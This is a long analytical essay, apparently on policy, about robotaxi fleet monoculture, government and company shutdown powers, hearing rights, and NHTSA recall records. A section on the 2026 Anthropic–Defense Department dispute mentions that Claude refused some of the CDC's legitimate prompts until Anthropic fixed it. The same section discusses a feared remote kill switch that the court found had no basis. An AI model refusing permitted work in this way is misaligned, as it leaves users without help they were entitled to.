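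The covariance is positive when the situations that are hard for the builder are also hard for the tester. Suppose one situation in ten is hard, and in those the builder errs half the time and the tester misses half of the errors. In the other nine, neither fails. Each then has an average failure rate of 5%, so if their failures were independent, a mistake would get through in 0.25% of situations. Instead, one gets through in 2.5%, ten times as many. Ghanem treats it as an open hypothesis that models which write, defend and test software all fail together in this way, since nobody has yet measured all three roles at once.

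*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) helps explain when a second model is worth having. If random choices during training caused a mistake, training again on the same data can produce a model that doesn't make it. But if a gap in the data caused the mistake, every model trained on that data is likely to share it.

Suppose an odd arrangement of traffic cones turns up once in a million miles on average. A company with a million miles of recordings has a 37% chance of having no example, and training ten models on those recordings doesn't change that. With five million miles, the chance falls below 1%. For rare road events, collecting more data can therefore help more than training more models. That favours a large operator, or a rule that makes operators share recordings of rare events.

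### The theory of monoculture and its critics

Academic work on algorithmic monoculture mostly concerns decisions such as hiring and lending. Its best-known result, from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), is that a shared algorithm can do harm even if nothing goes wrong with it.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or buy a ranking from a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. They hire in random order. When both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire takes the algorithm's second choice. If it had used its own recruiters, it would have had a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates, which can catch the algorithm's mistakes.

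Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, however accurate human recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally choose even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it. Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. The result doesn't hold for every algorithm, since one that was almost always right would beat the recruiters even if both firms used it.

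Raghavan later took a more favourable view of monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, written with the philosopher Brian Hedden. A common objection is that an applicant whom a shared algorithm rejects will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will go without a job however many algorithms there are. They also think that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct in a single algorithm. They give more weight to the loss of independent opinions, but suggest that one system could keep most of the benefit of independence by combining several algorithms, if that proves practical.

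Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem has little direct bearing on robotaxis. In their model, the second firm suffers because the first has already hired a candidate, whereas one car braking correctly for a pedestrian doesn't prevent the next car from doing the same.

The reply about jobs doesn't apply well to cars either, because the number of unemployed applicants is fixed in advance and the number of stopped cars isn't. Correlation doesn't change the average number of failures, but it changes how many happen on the worst day, which matters on the road. A combined system would help with shared flaws, but it would still have one operator and one update channel.

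*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) argues that people should have several routes to an opportunity, so that no single set of algorithms can close them all. A similar worry about exclusion applies to pedestrians' safety around robotaxis. If one company's software is slow to recognise people in a certain kind of wheelchair, and that company runs every robotaxi in a city, those people face the same danger from every robotaxi they meet. In a city with four companies, they might face it from one in four. The average risk over all pedestrians could be the same in both cities, so it would not show this difference.

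### Diversity and the cost of stopping a fleet

Stopping one fleet also does less harm when there are others to replace it. If other robotaxi fleets as safe as a healthy Waymo took over half of the lost miles and human drivers took over the rest, the threshold for a full stop would fall from 5.6 to about 3.3. If the other fleets took over every mile, almost any increase in danger would justify a stop. A regulator could then act on weaker evidence, and the operator would find it harder to argue that its passengers had no safer way to travel.

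Rival companies may not have enough spare cars for that, at least in the first days. Defects also take longer to show up in smaller fleets. If four companies split Waymo's current mileage evenly, each would have fewer than one injury crash a week and would need about four times as long as Waymo to see the same pattern in its own figures. Regulators could shorten that delay by pooling the companies' crash reports, but only for faults the companies have in common.

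San Francisco had two large driverless fleets in October 2023, and Waymo's cars kept running after the state suspended Cruise. By the time of the State Assembly's list, only Waymo held a deployment permit, so if an order had stopped all of its cars, most of its passengers would have had to go back to human drivers or public transport.

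## The view that shutdown power will be abused, and the limits meant to prevent it

The arguments so far cover fleets stopped by accident or because the cars are dangerous, but someone could also stop a fleet for reasons unrelated to safety. Civil liberties groups worry that governments will use emergency powers against their opponents. Right-to-repair campaigners, who want people to be free to fix the machines they buy, object that a manufacturer with a remote off-switch still controls a machine after selling it. Some governments fear that a foreign rival could disable their buses or power equipment through the company that built them.

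All of these critics expect that a power, once it exists, will eventually be misused. A switch works the same way whatever the user's motive, and officials who create one for runaway robotaxis can't choose their successors. The same is true of the power to close a road or a restaurant, which most people accept. The strength of the objection depends on how often people have misused such powers and how easily others could correct the misuse. Many companies and governments can disable machines remotely. Proven cases of one doing so for a bad reason exist but are much rarer.

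### Companies that disable their own products

In May 2022 an unnamed source told CNN that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of the machines ended up in Chechnya, where the thieves found them locked remotely. The story rests largely on one source and doesn't make clear who sent the command. If it is accurate, it shows that somebody could disable the machines from hundreds of miles away, but not that anyone abused that power, since the rightful owner presumably wanted them locked. The writer Cory Doctorow pointed out at the time that anyone who hacked or pressured the manufacturer could lock an honest farmer's machines in the same way.

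A Polish case comes closer to abuse. In 2022 several trains built by Newag would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired the hacker group Dragon Sector, which reported finding code that locked a train after it had spent time at a Newag competitor's workshop. Code like that would push railways towards paying Newag for maintenance. Newag denied putting it there and sued the hackers. The hackers gave detailed evidence that the locks existed, but who wrote them and why is disputed.

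A company that owns its fleet can gain leverage by threatening to leave, without any hidden code. Uber and Lyft stopped serving Austin in May 2016, two days after voters kept a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers. Both companies had said before the vote that they would leave. They returned a year later, after Texas passed a law overriding the city's rule. A robotaxi operator could make the same threat, and it would have more force in a city where people had given up their own cars.

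### Suppliers in another country

Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain in 2025 to isolate them from outside signals. One came from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and that this access included the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus did not have over-the-air updates.

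Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus this way, and it said that nobody could drive the buses remotely. The test showed only that Yutong could stop them, as any robotaxi operator can stop its own cars. For the feared attack to happen, the Chinese government would have to order it, and Yutong would have to accept losing most of its foreign customers. That might happen in a war, which is the case that worries governments, but the test doesn't show how likely it is. Ruter responded sensibly by planning stricter security requirements for future purchases, and a delay on incoming signals so that it could inspect updates before they reached the buses.

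A case involving neither China nor vehicles provides better evidence that a foreign government's decision can cut off a customer. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The EU had passed a public law rather than secretly commandeering a supplier, and Microsoft, an American company with business in Europe, applied that law to a customer in India.

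Robotaxis can also have suppliers of this kind. Waymo's newest car, the Ojai, is Chinese-made (Ars Technica, 2026), although the driving system is Waymo's own. An operator can limit the risk as Ruter did, by finding out what each part of the vehicle can receive from outside and who can send it.

### Governments that cut people off

Governments have often misused one kind of central switch, the power to shut down the internet. Access Now, a digital rights group, and its partners counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Governments ordered them during conflicts, protests and elections, and sometimes to stop pupils from cheating in exams. They usually cited public safety. The phone companies that carried out the orders had little choice, because they generally needed a government licence to operate. Robotaxi operators depend on permits in the same way.

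If a city's cars were centrally controlled, an official could keep people away from a protest without deploying any police. No government has been reliably documented doing this with robotaxis. The nearest event is probably Waymo's withdrawal from downtown Los Angeles in June 2025, after people set several of its cars on fire during protests against immigration raids. Waymo had an obvious reason to protect its cars and passengers, but its withdrawal also meant that people could no longer take a Waymo to or from the protest. An order from an official who disliked the protesters would have had the same effect.

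Robotaxis are a poor tool for such an official as long as most people can drive, walk or take a train instead, but the danger grows as people come to depend on the fleets. California's emergency geofencing messages, which clear driverless cars from an area, seem to be the easiest power for an official to misuse in this way, because they take effect within minutes and require no finding about the cars. However, each message covers only a marked area for a stated time.

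### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, treated the AI company Anthropic as a security risk, partly because of an off-switch that the company didn't have. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

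On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. In a four-page memo justifying the designation, his department warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

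The government never identified a technical means of doing this. Anthropic gave evidence that it hands over a finished model and afterwards can't alter it, shut it down or see what the department types into it. Each new version is a separately trained model, which the department tests before deciding whether to use it. The government didn't rebut this evidence. At a hearing in March, Judge Rita Lin wondered why a company's questions would "lead to suspicion that they might build in a kill switch", according to S&P Global.

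That finding applies to Claude on the department's systems, but not to every way of supplying a model. In the ordinary commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect use that the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using that version in 2025 when Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A robotaxi operator does have the kind of power the memo described.

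The government's conduct is the better example of abuse. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The evidence included officials' own statements, such as Hegseth's post accusing the company of "arrogance". Officials' actions also didn't fit the stated fear. Shortly before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had warned that he might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the official who had written the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

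This is a strong finding, but it comes from one trial judge, and the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A second designation rests on a different statute, according to Anthropic's (2026) brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. That court refused in April to pause it, although the judges thought the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. In reasoning quoted by MeriTalk, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. The case was still open at the end of August.

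The department was free to buy from another supplier, as Lin acknowledged. The abuse was punishing a critic with a security power meant for saboteurs. The comparison with a robotaxi permit is loose, because Claude stayed available to the public and to Anthropic's other customers. A state that withdrew a permit for the same reason would do more immediate damage to the service.

### Officials who favour a competitor

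A regulator may also want to protect the rivals of a company it regulates, particularly if it is one of them. North Carolina's dental board consisted mostly of practising dentists when it sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, and many did. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because the state had not actively supervised it.

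San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System has a similar mixture of roles. It runs the region's public transport and also regulates taxis and other for-hire vehicles for ten cities, according to Self Driving Cars 360. The president of the local taxi drivers' union told the same site that Waymo's cars were "not fair competition". Times of San Diego (2025) reported that the agency's Taxi Advisory Committee voted in November 2025 to oppose the expansion of driverless cars and to recommend that the full board challenge Waymo before both state regulators.

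The city council's campaign also had mixed motives, which its leaders acknowledged openly. Sean Elo-Rivera, the councilmember most associated with it, told 10News that many people were "helping pay the bills" by driving. KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026) announced that transport workers and labour leaders would join Elo-Rivera and a colleague on the day of the council's vote. Giraudet (2026), in *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles*, called the resolution a first step. It was a request to the state and didn't stop any cars. Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, reported that local transport officials asked for more control again in November, after California's freeway restriction and an incident at a trolley station.

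If the state gave San Diego this power, it would matter a lot who held it. A transit agency that sells rides, licenses taxis and can also stop robotaxis would have a conflict of interest even if all its staff were honest. The elected council would have less of a conflict, but it would still hear more from taxi drivers than from people who might have ridden in a Waymo.

The 2026 dispute in Washington, D.C., was about whether to allow driverless taxis at all. In October, Janeese Lewis George, a councilmember then expected to be the next mayor, called it "irresponsible" to rush a bill allowing them when AI threatened so many jobs (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*). A city council committee voted the bill down on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). California's freeway restriction had taken effect the day before, but the state didn't announce it until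 17 November, so it probably didn't influence the vote.

An elected council is entitled to consider protecting jobs when it decides whether to allow a new business, whether or not that is good policy. A safety regulator would be abusing its power if it declared a working fleet an imminent hazard in order to protect jobs. Neither San Diego nor Washington is an example of such abuse.

### Has any robotaxi suspension been political?

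Nobody has credibly shown that a suspension or restriction of a robotaxi fleet was political. Even if Koopman is right that California suspended Cruise in 2023 largely because officials felt duped, punishing a company for misleading a safety regulator isn't political. When the DMV restricted Waymo in November 2026, it cited repeated entries into construction zones and an incident on Highway 280 in which a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic, Paoletto reported. Waymo didn't accuse the state of having another motive, and said it was working with officials to get back on the freeways.

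This record is only mildly reassuring. In the Anthropic case, officials posted their motive on social media and a lawsuit made their internal documents public. A more discreet official could give a plausible safety reason for a political order, since a fleet of thousands of cars will nearly always have had some recent incident to cite. A company that expects to need the regulator's approval for its next ten cities also has good reason not to complain.

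An official can also do harm by delaying a decision. In July 2026, a California agency's delayed decision was keeping Waymo out of parts of the state and preventing it from charging for rides in the Ojai, according to Ars Technica. Delays usually have ordinary causes, and there is no sign that this one was deliberate. But a right to a hearing that begins when a company receives an order does not help a company that is still waiting for a decision.

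### Challenging an order in California

An operator's right to a hearing depends on whether the California DMV gave 30 days' notice or acted immediately. The entries below come from the deployment rules in the DMV's order.

| | Order with 30 days' notice | Immediate order |
|---|---|---|
| Time to request a hearing | 10 days after receiving the order | 5 days after receiving the order |
| Latest date for the hearing | Before the order takes effect | 21 days after the request |
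| The fleet in the meantime | Keeps running; if the department hasn't decided in time, it must postpone the order | Stays stopped or restricted |
| Who hears the case | The DMV's director, or a DMV officer or employee whom the director appoints | The same |
| Who has to make the case | Not stated | The operator, for a suspension; not stated for a restriction |

If Waymo received the freeway order on 11 November and used all five days to request a hearing, the department could have held the hearing as late as 7 December. Waymo would have stayed off the freeways until then. The sections on hearings don't set a deadline for the decision that follows an immediate order, but the state's general law on hearings applies to matters they don't cover.

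Under the rules, a company at a hearing can dispute only whether one of the listed grounds exists. It can argue, for example, that a few wrong turns into work zones weren't an imminent hazard. A bad motive isn't one of the listed grounds, so an operator that believed it was the victim of retaliation would probably have to take that claim to court, as Anthropic did.

The difference between the two columns gives the department a reason to call a danger imminent even when the department could wait to act. If the department gives notice, the operator keeps earning money while the department prepares its case, so delay favours the operator. After an immediate order, delay costs the operator money.

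### What US law requires in an emergency

The Constitution requires fair procedure before a government takes away liberty or property, and courts have long applied this requirement to licences that people need for their work. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a court weighs what the person or company stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake that further safeguards would prevent, and what the government needs, including the burden of extra procedure.

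When a danger is truly urgent, the government can be justified in acting first and holding the hearing afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize poultry that its inspectors considered rotten, since the owner could sue later. A driverless fleet that keeps entering closed lanes where people are working seems to pose the same problem. California's power to act before a hearing is therefore very likely constitutional when the hazard really is imminent.

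The hearing must then follow fairly quickly. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a horse trainer over a drugged horse. The Court allowed the suspension without a prior hearing but objected that state law didn't guarantee a prompt one afterwards, and that officials could take another 30 days to decide. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court upheld a law that allowed up to 90 days between a suspended banker's request for a hearing and the final decision. California's 21 days compares well, but the state sets no deadline for the decision, which could cause trouble if the department took months.

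The other two features that critics dislike, the burden on the operator and the hearing officer from inside the department, would probably also be upheld. The Court has said that outside criminal law, which side bears the burden of persuasion is normally not a federal constitutional matter. Asking the operator to explain its own software is also reasonable, because the operator has the data. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Court allowed a single agency to investigate a case and then judge it. However, it does not allow people to judge cases in which they have a personal stake. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), it agreed that Alabama's optometry board, made up of independent optometrists, could not judge rivals who worked for a chain of opticians. A DMV employee gains nothing when Waymo stops operating, although a taxi regulator in San Diego might.

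The Anthropic ruling is most useful for judging what counts as urgent. The government argued that the company could object afterwards, but Lin answered that the government had shown no urgent need to skip a hearing beforehand. She found that a chance to reply would have helped, because the whole risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding that Anthropic could easily have cleared up. Lin's court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, also relied on an August 2026 decision about Hesai, a Chinese maker of the laser sensors that many self-driving cars use. Unless there is a particular need for haste, the government must first give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company respond, at least in writing.

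On that reasoning, the DMV's weakest point in the Cruise case was its timing. It had the full video for 11 days before it suspended the permits, long enough to send a company the evidence and read a two-page reply. Vogt's phone call to the department's director on the last morning was better than nothing, but a company can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. In its defense, the DMV could have pointed out that it had good reason to distrust any reply from Cruise.

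A constitutional shutdown order can still be a mistake, and a mistaken order harms people outside the company. By Waymo's figures, there would be about 46 more injury crashes if human drivers took over every mile of its national fleet for the 26 days that an operator might wait for a hearing. A California order would cause fewer because it covers only part of the fleet, but the added crashes are still a reason to hold the hearing sooner than the Constitution requires.

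### Getting an order lifted

The DMV must lift an order once the operator has addressed the deficiencies. This gives the operator some protection, but the department decides whether the operator has addressed them. The rules set no deadline for the department to respond to the operator's data, and an immediate restriction doesn't expire automatically.

The conditions for Waymo's return to California freeways show how a shutdown can become open-ended. Waymo has to prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and what Paoletto called "other complex roadway conditions". The first two match the incidents behind the order, but the third is so broad that an official who wanted to keep Waymo off the freeways could always find another complex condition to cite.

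A numerical test would be fairer, but the operator has to be able to finish it. If a fleet drives a certain distance without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about three divided by that distance. To show fewer than one wrongful entry per million freeway miles, Waymo would need three million miles without one. A hundred test cars, each driving 200 freeway miles a day with a specialist on board, would take 150 days. Counting work zones would be quicker. Passing 300 zones without an error would show an error rate below 1% per zone, and passing 3,000 would show a rate below 0.1%. The specialists would have to record every mistake they prevented, and the state would need to check those records.

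The state could put whatever number it chose in the order itself. Waymo would then know what it had to do, and a judge could tell whether the state was changing the requirement.

### Safeguards and what they cost in an emergency

Requiring an authority to publish its reasons is the least burdensome safeguard. The authority can stop the cars first and publish a page of reasons a day or two later, without delaying the emergency response. It might have to withhold some details, such as a security flaw that others could exploit. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the supply-chain designation only after it had sued. California's hearing rules don't require the department to publish an order or its reasons.

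Automatic expiry forces an authority to justify an order again after a fixed time. India has tried this with internet shutdowns. Its Supreme Court ruled in January 2020, in a case about Kashmir, that indefinite shutdowns were unlawful and that the government must publish its orders. Later that year the government limited each order to 15 days. But officials in Kashmir kept renewing their restrictions, and fast mobile internet didn't return until February 2021, about 18 months after they cut it off. The committees that review such orders are made up of senior government officials, so expiry mostly meant that officials had to issue new orders.

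For a robotaxi fleet, the main risk of expiry is that a dangerous fleet might return because somebody missed a deadline. The freeway restriction Waymo imposed on itself in May 2026 lasted 37 days before the company began returning to freeways, so a 15-day order would have needed two renewals. That isn't much work for a department dealing with one or two large fleets. It would be wise to let an order continue for a few days while a renewal is pending, and to have somebody outside the department decide whether to renew it.

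California's Office of Administrative Hearings already employs independent judges who hear cases for many other state agencies. Sending robotaxi cases there would not delay a shutdown in the first hours of an emergency, because the order would stay in force until the judge ruled. The judges would know less about driving software than the DMV's staff do and would need experts, but they need not be slower. A federal judge provisionally blocked the first Anthropic designation 27 days after it was announced, about as long as a California operator might wait for a hearing inside the DMV. Independent judges can disagree, as the two courts in the Anthropic dispute did at first, but an outside decision is still the best protection against an official with a grudge.

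Requiring two officials to approve an order is a weaker safeguard when both work for the same person. Two other senior officials recommended Anthropic's designation before Hegseth signed it. The department's regulations also called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but the only analysis in the record came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. All of them worked for Hegseth, who had already announced the result. A second approval is a stronger check if it comes from another agency, such as the Highway Patrol. In an emergency, waiting for that approval could delay a shutdown by a critical hour, or by a night if nobody answers the phone. To avoid this delay, the rules could let one official alone order a stop of up to 24 hours and require a second approval to extend it.

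Narrow restrictions limit the damage from an abusive order as well as from a mistaken one. The statute behind Anthropic's first designation required Hegseth to find that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available, and the record contained no explanation of what alternatives he had considered. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that the company's lawyer likewise argued in the second case that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs. When California's DMV suspends a permit, the state's rules don't require it to explain why a restriction wouldn't be enough.

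A duty to explain a shutdown would make it harder for officials to disguise a punishment as a precaution. But explaining takes time, and in the first hours officials may not know whether a fault affects one road type or all of them. If they close too few roads to the fleet, someone may get hurt on one they left open. The rules could let them stop more of the fleet than they think necessary on the first day, then give them a week to narrow the order or explain in writing why they can't.

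## Do fleet-wide updates remove the defect?

How long a fleet has to stay off the road depends on whether the operator's repair works. Operators can install new software on every car within days, but it is harder to establish whether the cars then stop making the mistake. The best evidence comes from the recall reports operators file with NHTSA.

### The recall record

Waymo, Cruise and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox filed 16 recalls of driving software between April 2023 and November 2026. Waymo filed eight of them. The June 2026 recall was Waymo's sixth, according to both the filings and The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). Waymo filed two more on 19 November.

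The table lists the recalls in order of filing. "None reported" in the last column is weak evidence that a repair worked, because operators don't routinely publish how often a recalled fault comes back.

| Operator | Vehicles | Fault | First known incident | Remedy installed | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 300 | Misjudging a braking articulated bus | 23 March 2023 | 25 March 2023 | None reported |
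| Cruise | 950 | Pulling over after hitting a pedestrian | 2 October 2023 | On test cars with drivers only | Untested; driverless service never resumed |
| Waymo | 444 | Misjudging the path of a truck under tow | 11 December 2023 | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 | None reported |
| Waymo | 672 | Hitting a utility pole | 21 May 2024 | 29 May to 6 June 2024 | None reported |
| Cruise | 1,194 | Braking hard with traffic close behind | By December 2022 | In stages to 13 May 2024 | Untested; driverless service never resumed |
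| Zoox | 258 | Braking hard unexpectedly | Not given | By 7 November 2024 | None reported |
| Zoox | 270 | Misjudging cars that edge out of driveways, above 40 mph | 8 April 2025 | 16 to 17 April 2025 | None reported |
| Waymo | 1,212 | Hitting gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | 7 November to 26 December 2024 | A collision on 11 December 2024, during the rollout |
| Zoox | 270 | Losing track of a person lying beside the car | 8 May 2025 | 21 May 2025 | None reported |
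| Waymo | 3,067 | Driving on past stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | 5 to 17 November 2025 | Yes |
| Zoox | 332 | Crossing lane lines near intersections | 26 August 2025 | 7 November and 19 December 2025 | The first update fixed only some causes |
| Waymo | 3,791 | Driving into floodwater on faster roads | 20 April 2026 | Interim limits on 20 April 2026 | Service pauses in four cities in May |
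| Waymo | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026 | Yes, by the autumn |
| Zoox | 105 | Driving into heavy smoke at a fire | 20 June 2026 | 15 July 2026 | None reported |
| Waymo | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | None by 30 November; cars kept off freeways | Does not apply |
| Waymo | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | Not given | By 6 November 2026 | Too early to tell |

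Waymo's eight recalls add up to 22,033 vehicles, nearly five times the size of its fleet, because the same cars were recalled repeatedly. That total is a poor measure of danger, since any fault in the shared software means recalling nearly every car.

In 12 of the 16 cases, the company had finished installing the new software before it filed the recall. With ordinary cars, the main worry after a recall is that owners won't bring them to a garage, so NHTSA mainly tracks how many vehicles have received the remedy. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter about the flood recall, NHTSA reminded Waymo that it had to file eight quarterly status reports and then three annual ones. Counting remedied vehicles is of little use for a robotaxi fleet. *Ads software may cause unexpected hard braking*, which reproduces NHTSA's data on a Zoox recall, lists a completion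 rate of 100%, which shows that every car has the new software but not that it fixes the defect.

### Narrow faults and broad ones

Most of the repairs with no reported recurrence dealt with narrow faults. In May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), this could happen only if the pole stood within the road's boundaries with no hard edge marked on the map, the software gave it a low damage score, it was in the car's path, and there was nothing else nearby for the car to avoid. Waymo corrected the software and the map within 16 days.

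Cruise's bus collision also came from a specific defect. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the rear half of an articulated bus hid the front half from the car. The software assumed the hidden half was still moving forward, so the car braked too late. Cruise updated its fleet two days after the collision and determined that the problem "would not recur".

Nine months after that, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle. Several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same truck, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Both companies' software had trouble predicting how two connected bodies would move, but Cruise's fix applied only to its own cars.

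Zoox twice stopped its driverless cars while it repaired them. After a collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, which injured nobody, it paused driverless service everywhere. Two days later it found that the fault arose only above 40 mph and reopened the slower areas, and it resumed full service after the update on 17 April, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) records. The next month, a scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox car and fell beside it, and the car began to move but did not touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) shows that Zoox paused its driverless cars again, for 13 days. This is close to how a fleet should be repaired, although it was easier for Zoox than it would be for Waymo, because the recalls covered only 270 vehicles, some of them test cars with drivers.

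The good record on narrow faults is weaker evidence for updates than it seems, because these faults might not have recurred soon even without a repair. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox found only one case of its cars driving into smoke at a fire. With 105 cars on the road, a year without a second case would be very little evidence that the repair had worked.

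Broad faults have several causes, and an update may remove only some of them. Waymo's cars had 16 known collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers over two years. Waymo wrote in its report to NHTSA that its final release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, a more modest claim than Cruise's. Zoox found 62 cases of cars crossing lane lines unnecessarily and traced them to causes including mislabelled double-parked vehicles, sudden route changes and clumsy attempts to keep intersections clear. Its first update addressed only some of them, and it needed a second six weeks later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025).

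A recall can also come long after most of the repair work. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), Cruise presented data showing that unexpected braking was less frequent in its cars than in those driven by humans. NHTSA still asked for a recall to close its investigation, and the remedy consisted of updates Cruise had already made over more than a year.

### School buses

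Waymo's school-bus correction targeted one cause, which was cars moving off to get out of the bus's way. It also included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses.

Axios reported that the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo had announced updates. Some of those cars may not have had the correction yet, since it didn't reach the whole fleet until 17 November. But reports continued, and by early January the district knew of 20 incidents in that school year, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

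Late installation doesn't explain an incident on 12 January 2026. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students on East Oltorf Street. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

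In this case the car stayed put at first, but a person gave it the wrong answer. Correcting how the software ranks its priorities would not have prevented that, although Waymo could have the car ask a second person or wait until the stop arm folds in. An update can therefore remove the defect that a recall report describes while the cars keep doing the same dangerous thing for another reason.

Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. That supports Waymo's argument that human drivers are bad at this too. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. But Waymo's cars could be better than human drivers at this and still have the fault. The NTSB is still investigating this incident and similar ones in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

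NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped school bus while students were getting off. On 6 November 2026 it replaced that investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reported that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

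The fact that most of the incidents happened after the update doesn't show whether it helped, because the cars also drove much more after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the correction, and roughly 36 more weeks of school passed before the query opened. The fleet also grew, from about two million miles a week when NHTSA began its investigation to more than four million in 2026. Assuming two million miles a week before the fix was complete and an average of three million afterwards, the fleet drove about 18 million miles in school weeks before the fix and 108 million after it, or six times as many.

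If the update had made no difference, about 86% of the incidents would have come after it. If 60% did, the rate per mile fell by three-quarters, and if 90% did, it rose by half. All three percentages count as "most", so that word doesn't establish whether the update helped. The estimate assumes that NHTSA counted incidents up to November 2026. If it stopped earlier, the rate after the update was higher than estimated here.

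Waymo's claim about citations suggests that later changes may have helped, but police don't cite every violation, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

### Flooded roads

Waymo's remedy for floods on 20 April 2026 left the defect in the software. The new limits only kept the cars away from places where Waymo expected flooding.

Limits of this kind depend on the forecast. A car may still encounter unexpected flooding if Waymo draws the limits too narrowly, but making them broad enough to be safe may require closing a whole city. In May, about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, attributed the suspension to extreme weather and to Waymo cars driving into flooded areas.

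It isn't clear whether the April limits failed on particular roads or whether Waymo stopped trusting them in very heavy rain. Either way, limiting service on certain roads wasn't enough to keep it running. The pause was sensible because the company had no software that could handle the water. NHTSA's letter of 11 May required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

The recall also covers only "higher speed roadways", so a later incident on a low-speed street could be just as bad for the car and its passengers without counting as a failure of this remedy.

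### Freeway construction zones

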